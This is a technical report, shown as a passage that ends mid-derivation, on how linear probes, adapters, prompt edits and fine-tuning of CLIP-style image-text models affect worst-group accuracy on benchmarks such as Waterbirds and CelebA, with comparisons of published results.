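# Linear Probes, Fine-Tuning and Contrastive Adapters for CLIP: Effects on Worst-Group Accuracy

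## CLIP classifiers, groups and worst-group accuracy

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, is a model that turns images and short texts into vectors of the same length, so that a program can measure how well a text fits an image. It can sort images into classes without training on the task. The user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose description fits best. Training a classifier on top of CLIP with labelled images usually raises accuracy. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists accuracies on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, of 76.2% for the best CLIP model without task training and 85.4% for the same model with a trained linear classifier on top.

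Both figures are averages, and an average can rise while accuracy on some kinds of image falls. A classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds may do very well overall but fail on ducks photographed in a forest, because the training data contained few such photographs. This report covers the extent to which training on top of CLIP causes such failures, and which training methods avoid them.

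### How CLIP classifies without task training

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder (a convolutional ResNet or a Vision Transformer) and a text encoder (a transformer). Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space, and its output vector is the embedding of the image or text.

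Training used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. A batch of N pairs has N² possible image-text pairings, of which N are real. The training loss pushed up the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings) of the real pairs and pushed down that of the other N² − N. The loss doesn't use class labels. A caption may describe the bird, the lake or both, so the embedding of a photograph may well carry information about both.

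To get a classifier, the user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the result through the text encoder. Write u for the embedding of an image and v_c for the text embedding of class c. The zero-shot classifier gives class c the probability

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(u, v_c)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k} \exp\left(\cos(u, v_k)/\tau\right)}$$

and picks the class with the highest one. The function on the right is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature τ is a number that CLIP learned in training, and it sets how sharply the probabilities react to small differences. At τ = 0.01, two classes whose cosines differ by only 0.02 get odds of about 7 to 1. The temperature has no effect on which class wins, so accuracy depends only on which text embedding lies nearest to the image.

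This rule is a linear classifier. If the columns of a matrix W are the class embeddings, scaled to length one, the scores are Wᵀu/τ, where u is also scaled to length one. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from a description of the classes. A zero-shot classifier therefore has the same form as a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings, but its weights come from text instead of labelled images.

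### Which weights each kind of training changes

The whole path from picture to class looks like this:

```
photo  → image encoder → image embedding ──┐


├→ cosine ÷ τ → softmax → class
prompt → text encoder  → class embeddings ─┘
```

Training can intervene at four places along it.

| | Image encoder | Image embedding | Text encoder | Class vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | frozen | unchanged | frozen | from a written prompt |
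| Linear probe | frozen | unchanged | frozen | trained directly |
| Adapter | frozen | goes through a small trained network | frozen | from a written prompt |
| Prompt learning | frozen | unchanged | frozen | from trained prompt vectors |
| Full fine-tuning | trained | changes | no longer needed once the class vectors exist | trained with the encoder |

Linear probes, adapters and prompt learning leave both encoders frozen. Full fine-tuning does not.

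A linear probe is the matrix W again, now fitted to labelled images. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, start it from the zero-shot class embeddings and let training move it from there. An adapter keeps the class embeddings and changes the image embedding instead. In the version of Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, it is a network with two layers,

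$$f(u) = W_2^\top\, \sigma(W_1^\top u),$$

where σ sets negative values to zero and the middle layer usually has 128 units, far fewer than the embedding has dimensions. The output takes the place of u in the zero-shot rule. Zhu and colleagues add a second network of this kind on the text side.

Prompt learning instead changes the input to the text encoder. CoOp, the best-known form, replaces the words "a photo of a" before the class name with 16 trainable vectors. The text encoder's weights stay frozen, but every training step requires a forward and backward pass through it, which makes prompt learning slower than fitting a probe.

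Because probes and adapters leave the encoder frozen, the user can compute all image embeddings once and store them. But if the embedding lacks the information that separates two classes in some group, no probe or adapter can recover it. Full fine-tuning can, in principle, because it changes the encoder that produces the embedding. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, take an intermediate approach and train only the final projections into the shared space.

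### Groups, and what an average leaves out

Most of the terms for describing uneven accuracy predate CLIP's use in this field. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided data into groups, one for each combination of a class label and a value of a second attribute. The attribute is spurious if it correlates with the class in the training data but isn't part of the class's definition.

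Their Waterbirds dataset illustrates the idea clearly because they created the correlation between bird type and background themselves. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. The two classes and two backgrounds give four groups.

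| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy if only the background counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

The last column shows a hypothetical classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" otherwise. It classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95%), but none of the 240 images in the two minority groups. Always predicting "landbird" would give 77%, so using the background adds 18 points of average accuracy, and recognising every bird perfectly would add only five more. Training for average accuracy therefore rewards relying on the background.

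Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1. Among those with a water background, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by less than 6 to 1. A land background is therefore a much stronger hint about the type of bird, so one would expect the minority group of waterbirds on land to have the lowest accuracy.

In symbols, let P be the distribution of the data and P_g the distribution within group g. The average error of a classifier f and its worst-group error are

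$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x)\neq y\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[f(x)\neq y\right].$$

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Zhang and Ré also report the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. This gap has to be read alongside the two accuracies, because a classifier that is equally bad on every group has a gap of zero.

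The average error is a sum of the group errors, each multiplied by the group's share of the data. This explains why the choice of shares matters so much on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare combinations more room in the validation and test sets, where half of each class appears on land and half on water, because a handful of images would have been too few to measure anything. A plain average over such a test set describes a world in which backgrounds carry no information. They therefore report an adjusted average: measure accuracy on each test group, then weight the groups by their shares of the training set,

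$$\text{Acc}_{\text{adj}} = \sum_g \alpha_g\, \text{Acc}_g, \qquad \alpha_g = \text{share of group } g \text{ in training}.$$

The classifier that uses only the background has a plain test average of 50%, an adjusted average of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Papers do not always state which average they report, but readers can sometimes work it out from the figures. Zhang and Ré report an average accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds for a classifier whose worst-group accuracy is 7.9%. Even the smallest test group holds about 11% of the test images, so a plain average could not exceed 90%, and theirs must be weighted.

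Some of the labels in Waterbirds are also wrong, as LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) mention in a footnote in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. They kept the errors so that their scores would stay comparable with earlier ones.

### What the training aims at

A method specifies which weights to update, which loss to use, and which images to compute it on. Most remedies for poor worst-group accuracy differ in the loss and the images.

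- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training: it minimises the average loss over the training images and ignores groups.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest, so it needs a group label for every training image.
- Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network and fits a new final linear layer on held-out data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use held-out data with equal numbers from every group, and call this deep feature reweighting (DFR).
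- A contrastive adapter is an adapter with an extra loss that pulls together embeddings of the same class that start far apart and pushes away nearby embeddings of other classes.
- WiSE-FT, from Wortsman and colleagues, averages the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the trained weights θ₁ into (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1.
- Methods with inferred groups guess who is in the minority. JTT ("just train twice"), for instance, trains a classifier by ERM, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those.

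These choices combine with the ones in the earlier table. A linear probe can use ERM or Group DRO, and WiSE-FT applies to both linear probes and fully fine-tuned encoders. When a paper reports only "ERM", the encoder may have been frozen or fine-tuned, so it helps to check which.

### Other datasets, and groups of people

Three more datasets recur in this literature. *MetaShift* (2022), by Weixin Liang and James Zou, is a collection of 12,868 sets of natural photographs, sorted by what else is in the picture. Work on groups uses a small subset in which the classes are cats and dogs and the spurious attribute is indoor or outdoor surroundings. Zhu and colleagues count 630 indoor cats, 153 outdoor cats, 402 indoor dogs and 635 outdoor dogs in training. The correlation is mild, since a classifier that used only the surroundings would get 70% right, compared with 95% on Waterbirds.

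Living-17 has no spurious attribute. It comes from *BREEDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks by Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry, and consists of 17 broad animal classes such as ape or bear, each made up of several finer ImageNet classes. The finer classes are the groups, so gibbons and gorillas are separate groups within the ape class. The original benchmark trains on some of the finer classes and tests on others. Zhang and Ré added 5% of the images from each unseen group to the training data, so that every group occurs in training. They describe the training data as balanced, with 1,009 to 1,076 images per group, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% unless the count leaves out the groups they added.

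CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the second attribute is sex. The 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 women who are not blond and 66,874 men who are not blond. The correlation between sex and hair color was not introduced deliberately. Unlike the background in Waterbirds, sex alone does little to predict the label, since most of the women are not blond either. A classifier that knew only a person's sex would do best by always answering "not blond", which gives an accuracy of 85%.

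Combining sex with the visible evidence of hair colour harms accuracy on blond men. In the training data, the odds against blond hair are about 3 to 1 for a woman and 48 to 1 for a man. A classifier that detects both hair and sex and minimises average error therefore needs about 15 times stronger evidence of blond hair to label a man blond than to label a woman blond. It will label pale hair in poor light as blond on a woman but not on a man. These errors barely affect average accuracy, since a classifier that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would score 99.1%.

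Getting hair colour wrong is harmless, but the same counts could describe a task where errors do harm. People would then get worse service because of their sex, and the system's published accuracy would not show it. Sagawa and colleagues give two reasons for looking beyond the average, equity and classifiers' reliance on misleading cues. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a medical example of the second, in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-ray scans.

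CelebA's male and female labels date from when its makers compiled it, and Zhang and Ré caution that they may be out of date. Worst-group accuracy for "blond men" is therefore the accuracy for people whom the dataset labels that way. Background labels don't have this problem, because whoever assembled the picture chose whether to put the bird on water.

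## Zero-shot worst-group accuracy and how prompts change it

Published zero-shot scores for the same model on the same images differ widely, which affects whether a trained classifier appears to do worse than zero-shot. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, published zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 36.6% to 54.2%. A linear probe that scored 45% would beat the lower baseline but not the higher one. Since zero-shot classification involves no training on the task, the variation probably comes from the text prompts.

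### Five scores for one model on Waterbirds

Four papers report zero-shot scores on Waterbirds for ResNet-50 and for ViT-L/14, a larger Vision Transformer. Three appeared in the previous section, and the fourth is *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023).

| Source | Prompt | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré, main text | "This is a picture of a [class]." | 36.6% | 25.7% |
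| Zhang and Ré, appendix | no separate prompt listed | 49.8% | not reported |
| Chuang and colleagues | "This is a picture of a [class]." | 39.6% | 45.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | OpenAI's released templates | 44.9% | 34.0% (336-pixel version) |
| Zhu and colleagues | "a type of bird, a photo of a [class]." | 54.2% | 26.5% |

It's easy to see why wording could matter this much. With two classes, the classifier only checks the sign of û·d, where û is the image embedding scaled to length one and d is the difference between the two class embeddings. Write û as μ + r, where μ is the average over all images and r is what distinguishes this one. Then

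$$\hat u^\top d = \mu^\top d + r^\top d.$$

The first term is the same for every photograph, so it acts as a threshold, though nobody chose its value. A new prompt changes d, which shifts this threshold as well as the rest of the score. Some landbirds are then classified as waterbirds, or the reverse, even if the new prompt describes the birds no better than the old one.

The accuracies that Yang and colleagues give for all four groups show both the background and the threshold at work.

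| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336-pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

With ResNet-50, accuracy falls by 49 points for landbirds and 33 points for waterbirds when the background doesn't match the bird. The larger model depends less on the background, but it tends to predict "landbird" on both backgrounds and misses 44% of waterbirds even on water. A better threshold would probably improve its worst-group accuracy of 34.0% somewhat. The two models also have different worst groups. ResNet-50 does worst on landbirds on water, whereas the training counts in Waterbirds suggest that a trained classifier would do worst on waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy before and after training may therefore refer to different groups.

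The discrepancy between Zhang and Ré's two zero-shot scores on Waterbirds, 36.6% and 49.8%, is harder to explain, and they give no reason for it. They also tested WiSE-FT, a weighted average of the zero-shot and trained weights, with mixing weights from 0 to 1, where 0 gives the zero-shot classifier itself. On Waterbirds, WiSE-FT scored 49.8% with an average accuracy of 91.0%, and both figures exactly match the appendix's zero-shot entry. According to the appendix, no mixture beat the zero-shot classifier there. So 49.8% is almost certainly the score of the zero-shot classifier used in the mixture. The conference version still lists 36.6% for zero-shot and 49.8% for WiSE-FT, which makes averaging appear to add 13 points when it probably added none.

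For each dataset, they tried several prompt templates and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. This requires group labels, so the "zero-shot" score involves some supervision. It should also favour the zero-shot classifier, yet two papers that used other wordings reported scores above 36.6%.

Prompt wording can't explain all of the differences between papers, though. Using the same template with ViT-L/14, Zhang and Ré got 25.7% and Chuang and colleagues got 45.3%. They may have spelled the class names or prepared the images differently, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell. The gap is larger on Living-17, where the groups are finer animal classes. Zhang and Ré report 6.0% for ResNet-50 and 4.0% for ViT-L/14, while Zhu and colleagues report 38.0% and 48.0% with a template that differs only in using "a photo of" instead of "This is a picture of".

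### Does zero-shot CLIP fail on blond men?

On CelebA, Zhang and Ré report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 74.0% for ResNet-50 and 62.1% for ViT-L/14, while Zhu and colleagues report 55.0% and 27.0%. Both papers use a prompt describing a photo of a celebrity "with blond hair", but Zhu and colleagues call the other class "non-blond hair". Because that phrase contains the word "blond", a text encoder may well place it close to "blond hair". Chuang and colleagues, whose prompts contrast blond with dark hair, got 75.9% and 72.8%. The name of the other class is the most likely cause of the gap between the first two papers, but this can't be confirmed because Zhang and Ré print only their blond prompt.

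The averages indicate that these classifiers make different mistakes. With ViT-L/14, Zhu and colleagues report an average of 85.9%. If the group that scored 27.0% were non-blond, the average could not exceed about 70%, because each non-blond group makes up roughly 40% of the images. The worst group must therefore be blond men or blond women, most of whom the classifier calls non-blond. Zhang and Ré's ResNet-50 classifier tends to make the opposite mistake. Its average is 81.9%, so about 18% of its answers are wrong, and blond people are too rare to account for more than about four of those 18 percentage points. The classifier must therefore have called at least one in six non-blond people blond.

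Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments because, they write, CLIP's accuracy does not drop for blond men. They conclude that CLIP never learned the correlation between sex and hair colour, but they give no figures. A classifier that calls too many people blond will do well on blond men whatever it has learned about sex, so their observation is compatible with the large gaps that others report. Their conclusion is more doubtful, because the text embeddings, at least, carry the association. Chuang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between class prompts and prompts that mention only a person's sex. The female prompts were closer to blond hair (0.85) than to dark hair (0.78), and the male prompts were closer to dark hair (0.83) than to blond hair (0.77).

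To fix a trained classifier that fails on blond men, it helps to know whether the zero-shot classifier fails on them too. If the zero-shot classifier classifies them accurately, the trained one learned the correlation between gender and hair color from the training images, and moving back towards the zero-shot weights should help. If the zero-shot classifier already fails on them, the trained one may have inherited the problem, particularly if training started from the class embeddings. Waterbirds with ResNet-50 is an example of the second case, because the zero-shot classifier already depends heavily on backgrounds.

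### Naming the group in the prompt

One response is to put the spurious attribute into the prompt. The user writes one description per group, such as "a waterbird on a land background", and the classifier returns the class of whichever description fits best. In principle this cancels the background: a photograph of a forest fits both land descriptions, and only the bird can decide between them. It does require the user to know what the attribute is. Zhang and Ré and Zhu and colleagues both tested the idea, with these changes in worst-group accuracy from plain to group-informed prompts:

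| Dataset and encoder | Zhang and Ré | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6% → 55.9% | 54.2% → 46.4% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7% → 27.4% | 26.5% → 25.4% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0% → 70.8% | 55.0% → 53.4% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1% → 72.4% | 27.0% → 66.9% |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 6.0% → 30.0% | not tested |
| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 4.0% → 48.0% | not tested |
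| MetaShift, ResNet-50 | not tested | 86.2% → 84.6% |
| MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | not tested | 93.2% → 93.9% |

The largest gains come where the plain prompt did badly. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré reached 55.9% with group information, barely better than Zhu and colleagues got without it. The method fits Living-17 most naturally because its groups are kinds of animal with their own names, and an image of a gibbon presumably matches "gibbon" better than "ape". The evidence that the method helps is weak when the groups differ by background. A phrase like "waterbird on land" mentions both water and land, and the text encoder may not encode which word describes the bird. Prompt learning trains the prompt on labelled images instead of finding it by trial and error.

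### Removing the attribute from the class embeddings

Chuang and colleagues leave the prompts alone and edit their embeddings. The method uses no training images, only more text.

They first write prompts that describe nothing but the spurious attribute, such as "This is a land background." or "This is a picture of an ocean." The embeddings of these prompts form the columns of a matrix A, and

$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

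removes from any vector the part that lies in the directions A spans. Applied to the class embeddings, this should leave a description of the bird without its surroundings. But a handful of prompts captures "background" only roughly. So they add pairs of prompts that name the same class with different attributes, such as a landbird with a land background and a landbird with a water background. If z_i and z_j are the embeddings of such a pair and S is the set of pairs, they look for the matrix P that minimises

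$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps P close to the original projection. The second pulls the two members of each pair together. The solution needs no iterative training. Write d for the difference between the two embeddings of a pair, and M for the average of ddᵀ over all pairs. Then

$$P^* = P_0\,(I+\lambda M)^{-1}.$$

The inverse shrinks each direction according to how much the pairs differ along it. A direction along which M has the value m is scaled by 1/(1 + λm). With their λ of 1,000, a direction with m = 0.05 would shrink to about a fiftieth of its length, while directions in which the pairs agree would not shrink. Two pairs were enough on CelebA. They apply P* to the class embeddings but not to the image embeddings.

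| Worst-group accuracy | Plain prompt | P₀ alone | P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 48.1% | 74.0% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 71.1% | 76.1% |

The calibrated version improves all four cases, and average accuracy never falls by more than 1.4 points. The plain projection makes CelebA worse. Its 61.4% for Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 may be a copying error, since the average and gap in that entry also match those for CelebA with ResNet-50. The pairs have to name the class. When Chuang and colleagues left out the class names, ResNet-50 fell to 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA, well below the plain prompt. They chose λ = 1,000 after seeing worst-group accuracy rise with λ. Measuring that accuracy requires labelled images, but λ = 200 already gives 71.8% on Waterbirds.

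I would expect the method to help little where the zero-shot classifier needs little correction, and the MetaShift results fit that. Zhu and colleagues report 86.2% with and without the correction for ResNet-50, and a slight loss with it for ViT-L/14.

P* is a more demanding baseline for trained classifiers than a plain prompt. For example, a method that uses thousands of labelled images to reach 60% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 would beat every plain prompt listed above but score lower than P*, which uses a few sentences about oceans and forests.

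Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, object that fixed prompts cannot cover biases their writer did not foresee. They ask a language model for attributes that tend to accompany each class and for scene descriptions that combine a class with an attribute. They use these texts to learn a projection that moves descriptions of the same class in different scenes closer together and descriptions of different classes in the same scene further apart. Unlike Chuang and colleagues, they also apply the projection to image embeddings. They report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier data-free corrections on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

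### Model size and training data across 194 models

All of these scores come from encoders that OpenAI released, but many others are now available. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models zero-shot. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Besides ImageNet and CelebA, the study used UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the task is to tell urban cars from country cars. The background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are spurious attributes, and both can be misleading. Combining the type of car with these two attributes gives eight groups.

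The table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to do better on ImageNet, but model size hardly predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Training dataset size is still a useful predictor. Prompts also matter. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 templates, the correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The new correlation is still weak, but with 194 models it would be statistically significant by conventional standards, unlike the original one.

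Large models often differ from small ones in their training data too, so the study also compared models that differ only in the size of the image encoder. Over 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars. The average loss on UrbanCars comes from the nine comparisons within Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, which average a loss of 14.9 points. The other 17 average a gain of 1.5, so the result doesn't show that scaling hurts in general.

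The case for carefully selected training data is also less clear than the study suggests. On UrbanCars, models trained on the filtered DFNDR-2B average 78.7%, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a dataset of similar size that Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered, average 54.1%. They attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the averages cover different architectures, and DFNDR-2B adds a further processing step to the filtering. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is filtered without that step, average 62.8%. At a billion pairs, models trained on the filtered DataComp and models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool both average 62.0%.

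Choosing another encoder can still raise the zero-shot baseline considerably. On CelebA, OpenAI's two ViT-B models have worst-group accuracies of 72.2% and 75.8% with this study's prompts. The best SigLIP model reaches 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

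## Linear probes that fall below zero-shot

A linear probe sometimes has lower worst-group accuracy than the zero-shot classifier, even though it learns its weights from labelled images. The most cited evidence comes from Zhang and Ré, whose two ResNet-50 probes scored 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA, far below every zero-shot score in the previous section. Later measurements support the CelebA result but not the Waterbirds one.

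### Probes on seven image datasets

Zhang and Ré trained their probes by ERM and repeated each run with three random seeds. They used group labels only on the validation images, to pick the learning rate, weight decay and stopping epoch. Tuning with these labels gave the probes some advantage in worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and encoder | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, probe | Average, zero-shot | Average, probe |
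|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 7.9% | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 65.9% | 87.3% | 97.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 11.9% | 81.9% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | 28.3% | 71.9% | 94.7% |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 6.0% | 53.3% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 4.0% | 84.0% | 86.6% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10.02, ResNet-50 | 39.1% | 51.3% | 69.9% | 77.7% |
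| CIFAR-10.02, ViT-L/14 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 93.2% | 96.1% |

Average accuracy rose in all eight cases, but worst-group accuracy fell in three. On three more image datasets, tested with ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 26 points. Probes thus had lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot on two of the seven image datasets, the only two with a spurious attribute.

Zhang and Ré point to group balance as the explanation. Probes help when the groups are similar in size, as in Living-17, and can hurt when some are rare. CIFAR-10.02 shows that rare groups alone don't make a probe hurt. It merges two collections of small photographs in ten classes, and each combination of class and collection is a group. The smaller collection supplies only about a tenth of the images, yet the probe helped. This is probably because each class mixes the collections in roughly the same proportion, so the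 collection doesn't help a probe predict the class.

Zhu and colleagues report the same ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 scores on Waterbirds and CelebA. The scores, including the averages, match to the decimal, so they are almost certainly the same measurements, not a replication. Their paper also adds other datasets. On MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors), the probe lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.2% to 75.4% with ResNet-50 and from 93.2% to 84.6% with ViT-L/14. On BAR, which contains photographs of six actions such as climbing and fishing, each tied to a typical place, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% to 54.9% with ResNet-50 but rose from 81.7% to 89.0% with ViT-L/14.

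The MetaShift drop is odd given the recipe Zhu and colleagues describe. They start every probe from the zero-shot weights, use a tiny learning rate in the first epoch, and keep the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The first epoch on MetaShift is about 15 small steps, so the probe should still be nearly the zero-shot classifier afterward and score about 86%. For it to end at 75.4%, the validation images would have to be quite misleading. These scores may well come from a different recipe.

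### Dai and Joshi's probes on Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) asked whether CLIP relies on backgrounds and whether a linear probe can extract the class despite them. They trained ordinary linear probes on a ViT and a ResNet version of CLIP for one epoch, without group labels. For Waterbirds, they also ran the zero-shot classifier with the prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird".

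| Worst-group accuracy | Zhang and Ré, zero-shot | Zhang and Ré, probe | Dai and Joshi, zero-shot | Dai and Joshi, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet | 36.6% | 7.9% | 36.1% | 61.4% |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 25.7% | 65.9% | 35.7% | 72.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet | 74.0% | 11.9% | not reported | 38.9% |
| CelebA, ViT | 62.1% | 28.3% | not reported | 47.2% |

The two papers report nearly the same zero-shot score for a ResNet on Waterbirds, but linear probing raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. They may not have used the same encoder, since Dai and Joshi label theirs only "CLIP ResNet". If it was the larger ResNet-101, their probe score would be consistent with the 62.9% that Zhu and colleagues report for a probe on that model.

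Other evidence suggests that ResNet-50 itself can do about as well. Prompt learning also produces a linear classifier on unchanged image embeddings, and Zhu and colleagues got 61.7% on Waterbirds when they trained prompts for ResNet-50 by ERM. So a linear classifier trained on average loss can do much better than 7.9% with these embeddings. The 7.9% is also an outlier among CLIP probes on Waterbirds, as Zhu and colleagues report gains over zero-shot for ResNet-101 (33.6% to 62.9%), ViT-B/32 (47.0% to 56.8%) and ViT-B/16 (34.0% to 66.5%).

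On CelebA, the papers agree that linear probes have lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification. Dai and Joshi's ResNet-50 probe scored 38.9%, below every ResNet-50 zero-shot score quoted earlier (55.0% to 75.9%). The ViT probe scored 47.2%, below two of the three zero-shot scores for ViT-L/14 but above the third, 27.0%, which came from the prompt that named the other class "non-blond hair". The size of the drop is less certain. Of the 180 blond men in the test set, Dai and Joshi's ResNet probe correctly classified 70, while Zhang and Ré's correctly classified about 21.

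The finding that an ordinary probe lowers worst-group accuracy below zero-shot holds up on CelebA, at least when the zero-shot prompt is reasonable. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the finding appears to depend on how one trains the probe.

### SigLIP 2 and a task with men and women

More recent encoders show the same split. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP trained on the public LAION data and a SigLIP 2 model of the same size, a newer image-text model from Google. Their second task is to tell men from women in composite pictures. They trained on data in which 95% of the pictures show women in kitchens or men on construction sites, and on data in which all of them do. The test sets contain equal shares of all four groups.

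| Worst-group accuracy | Zero-shot | Probe, 95% follow the pattern | Probe, 100% follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 51.3% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Men and women, CLIP | 48.3% | 23.4% | 5.3% |
| Men and women, SigLIP 2 | 64.2% | 32.3% | 9.3% |

When the correlation was 95%, the probes improved on zero-shot for birds but fell far below it for people. SigLIP 2 does better than CLIP on both tasks, but it loses more on people, 32 points compared with 25. The correlation is equally strong in both tasks, so its strength can't explain why they differ, but how visible the class is might. A bird's shape takes up a large part of a Waterbirds picture, whereas the cues that separate men from women may be small compared with a whole kitchen.

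The last column shows the effect of a few counterexamples in the training data. Without any, the bird probes scored less than half as high as zero-shot classification. When counterexamples made up 5% of the training images, the probes scored 37 points higher for CLIP and 46 points higher for SigLIP 2.

### A model with two coordinates

A small model can show how labelled images make a classifier worse. Suppose the embedding of a Waterbirds image has just two coordinates,

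$$x = (c\,y,\; b\,a),$$

where y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The number c is the size of the class coordinate and b is the size of the background coordinate. A probe with weights w gets an image right if y(w·x) is positive. Training minimises the average logistic loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\right).$$

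Start with all weights at zero. Every image then contributes equally to the gradient, and one step with learning rate η gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(c,\; r\,b), \qquad r = \text{average of } y\,a .$$

The product ya is +1 for the 4,555 training images whose background matches the bird and −1 for the other 240. Hence r = (4,555 − 240)/4,795 = 0.90. For an image in a minority group, where ya = −1, the score in favour of the right class is

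$$y\,(w\cdot x) = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(c^2 - 0.90\,b^2\right).$$

This is negative when b exceeds c/√0.90, or about 1.05c. So if the background coordinate is more than about 5% larger than the class coordinate, then after the first step the probe gets every minority image wrong and every majority image right.

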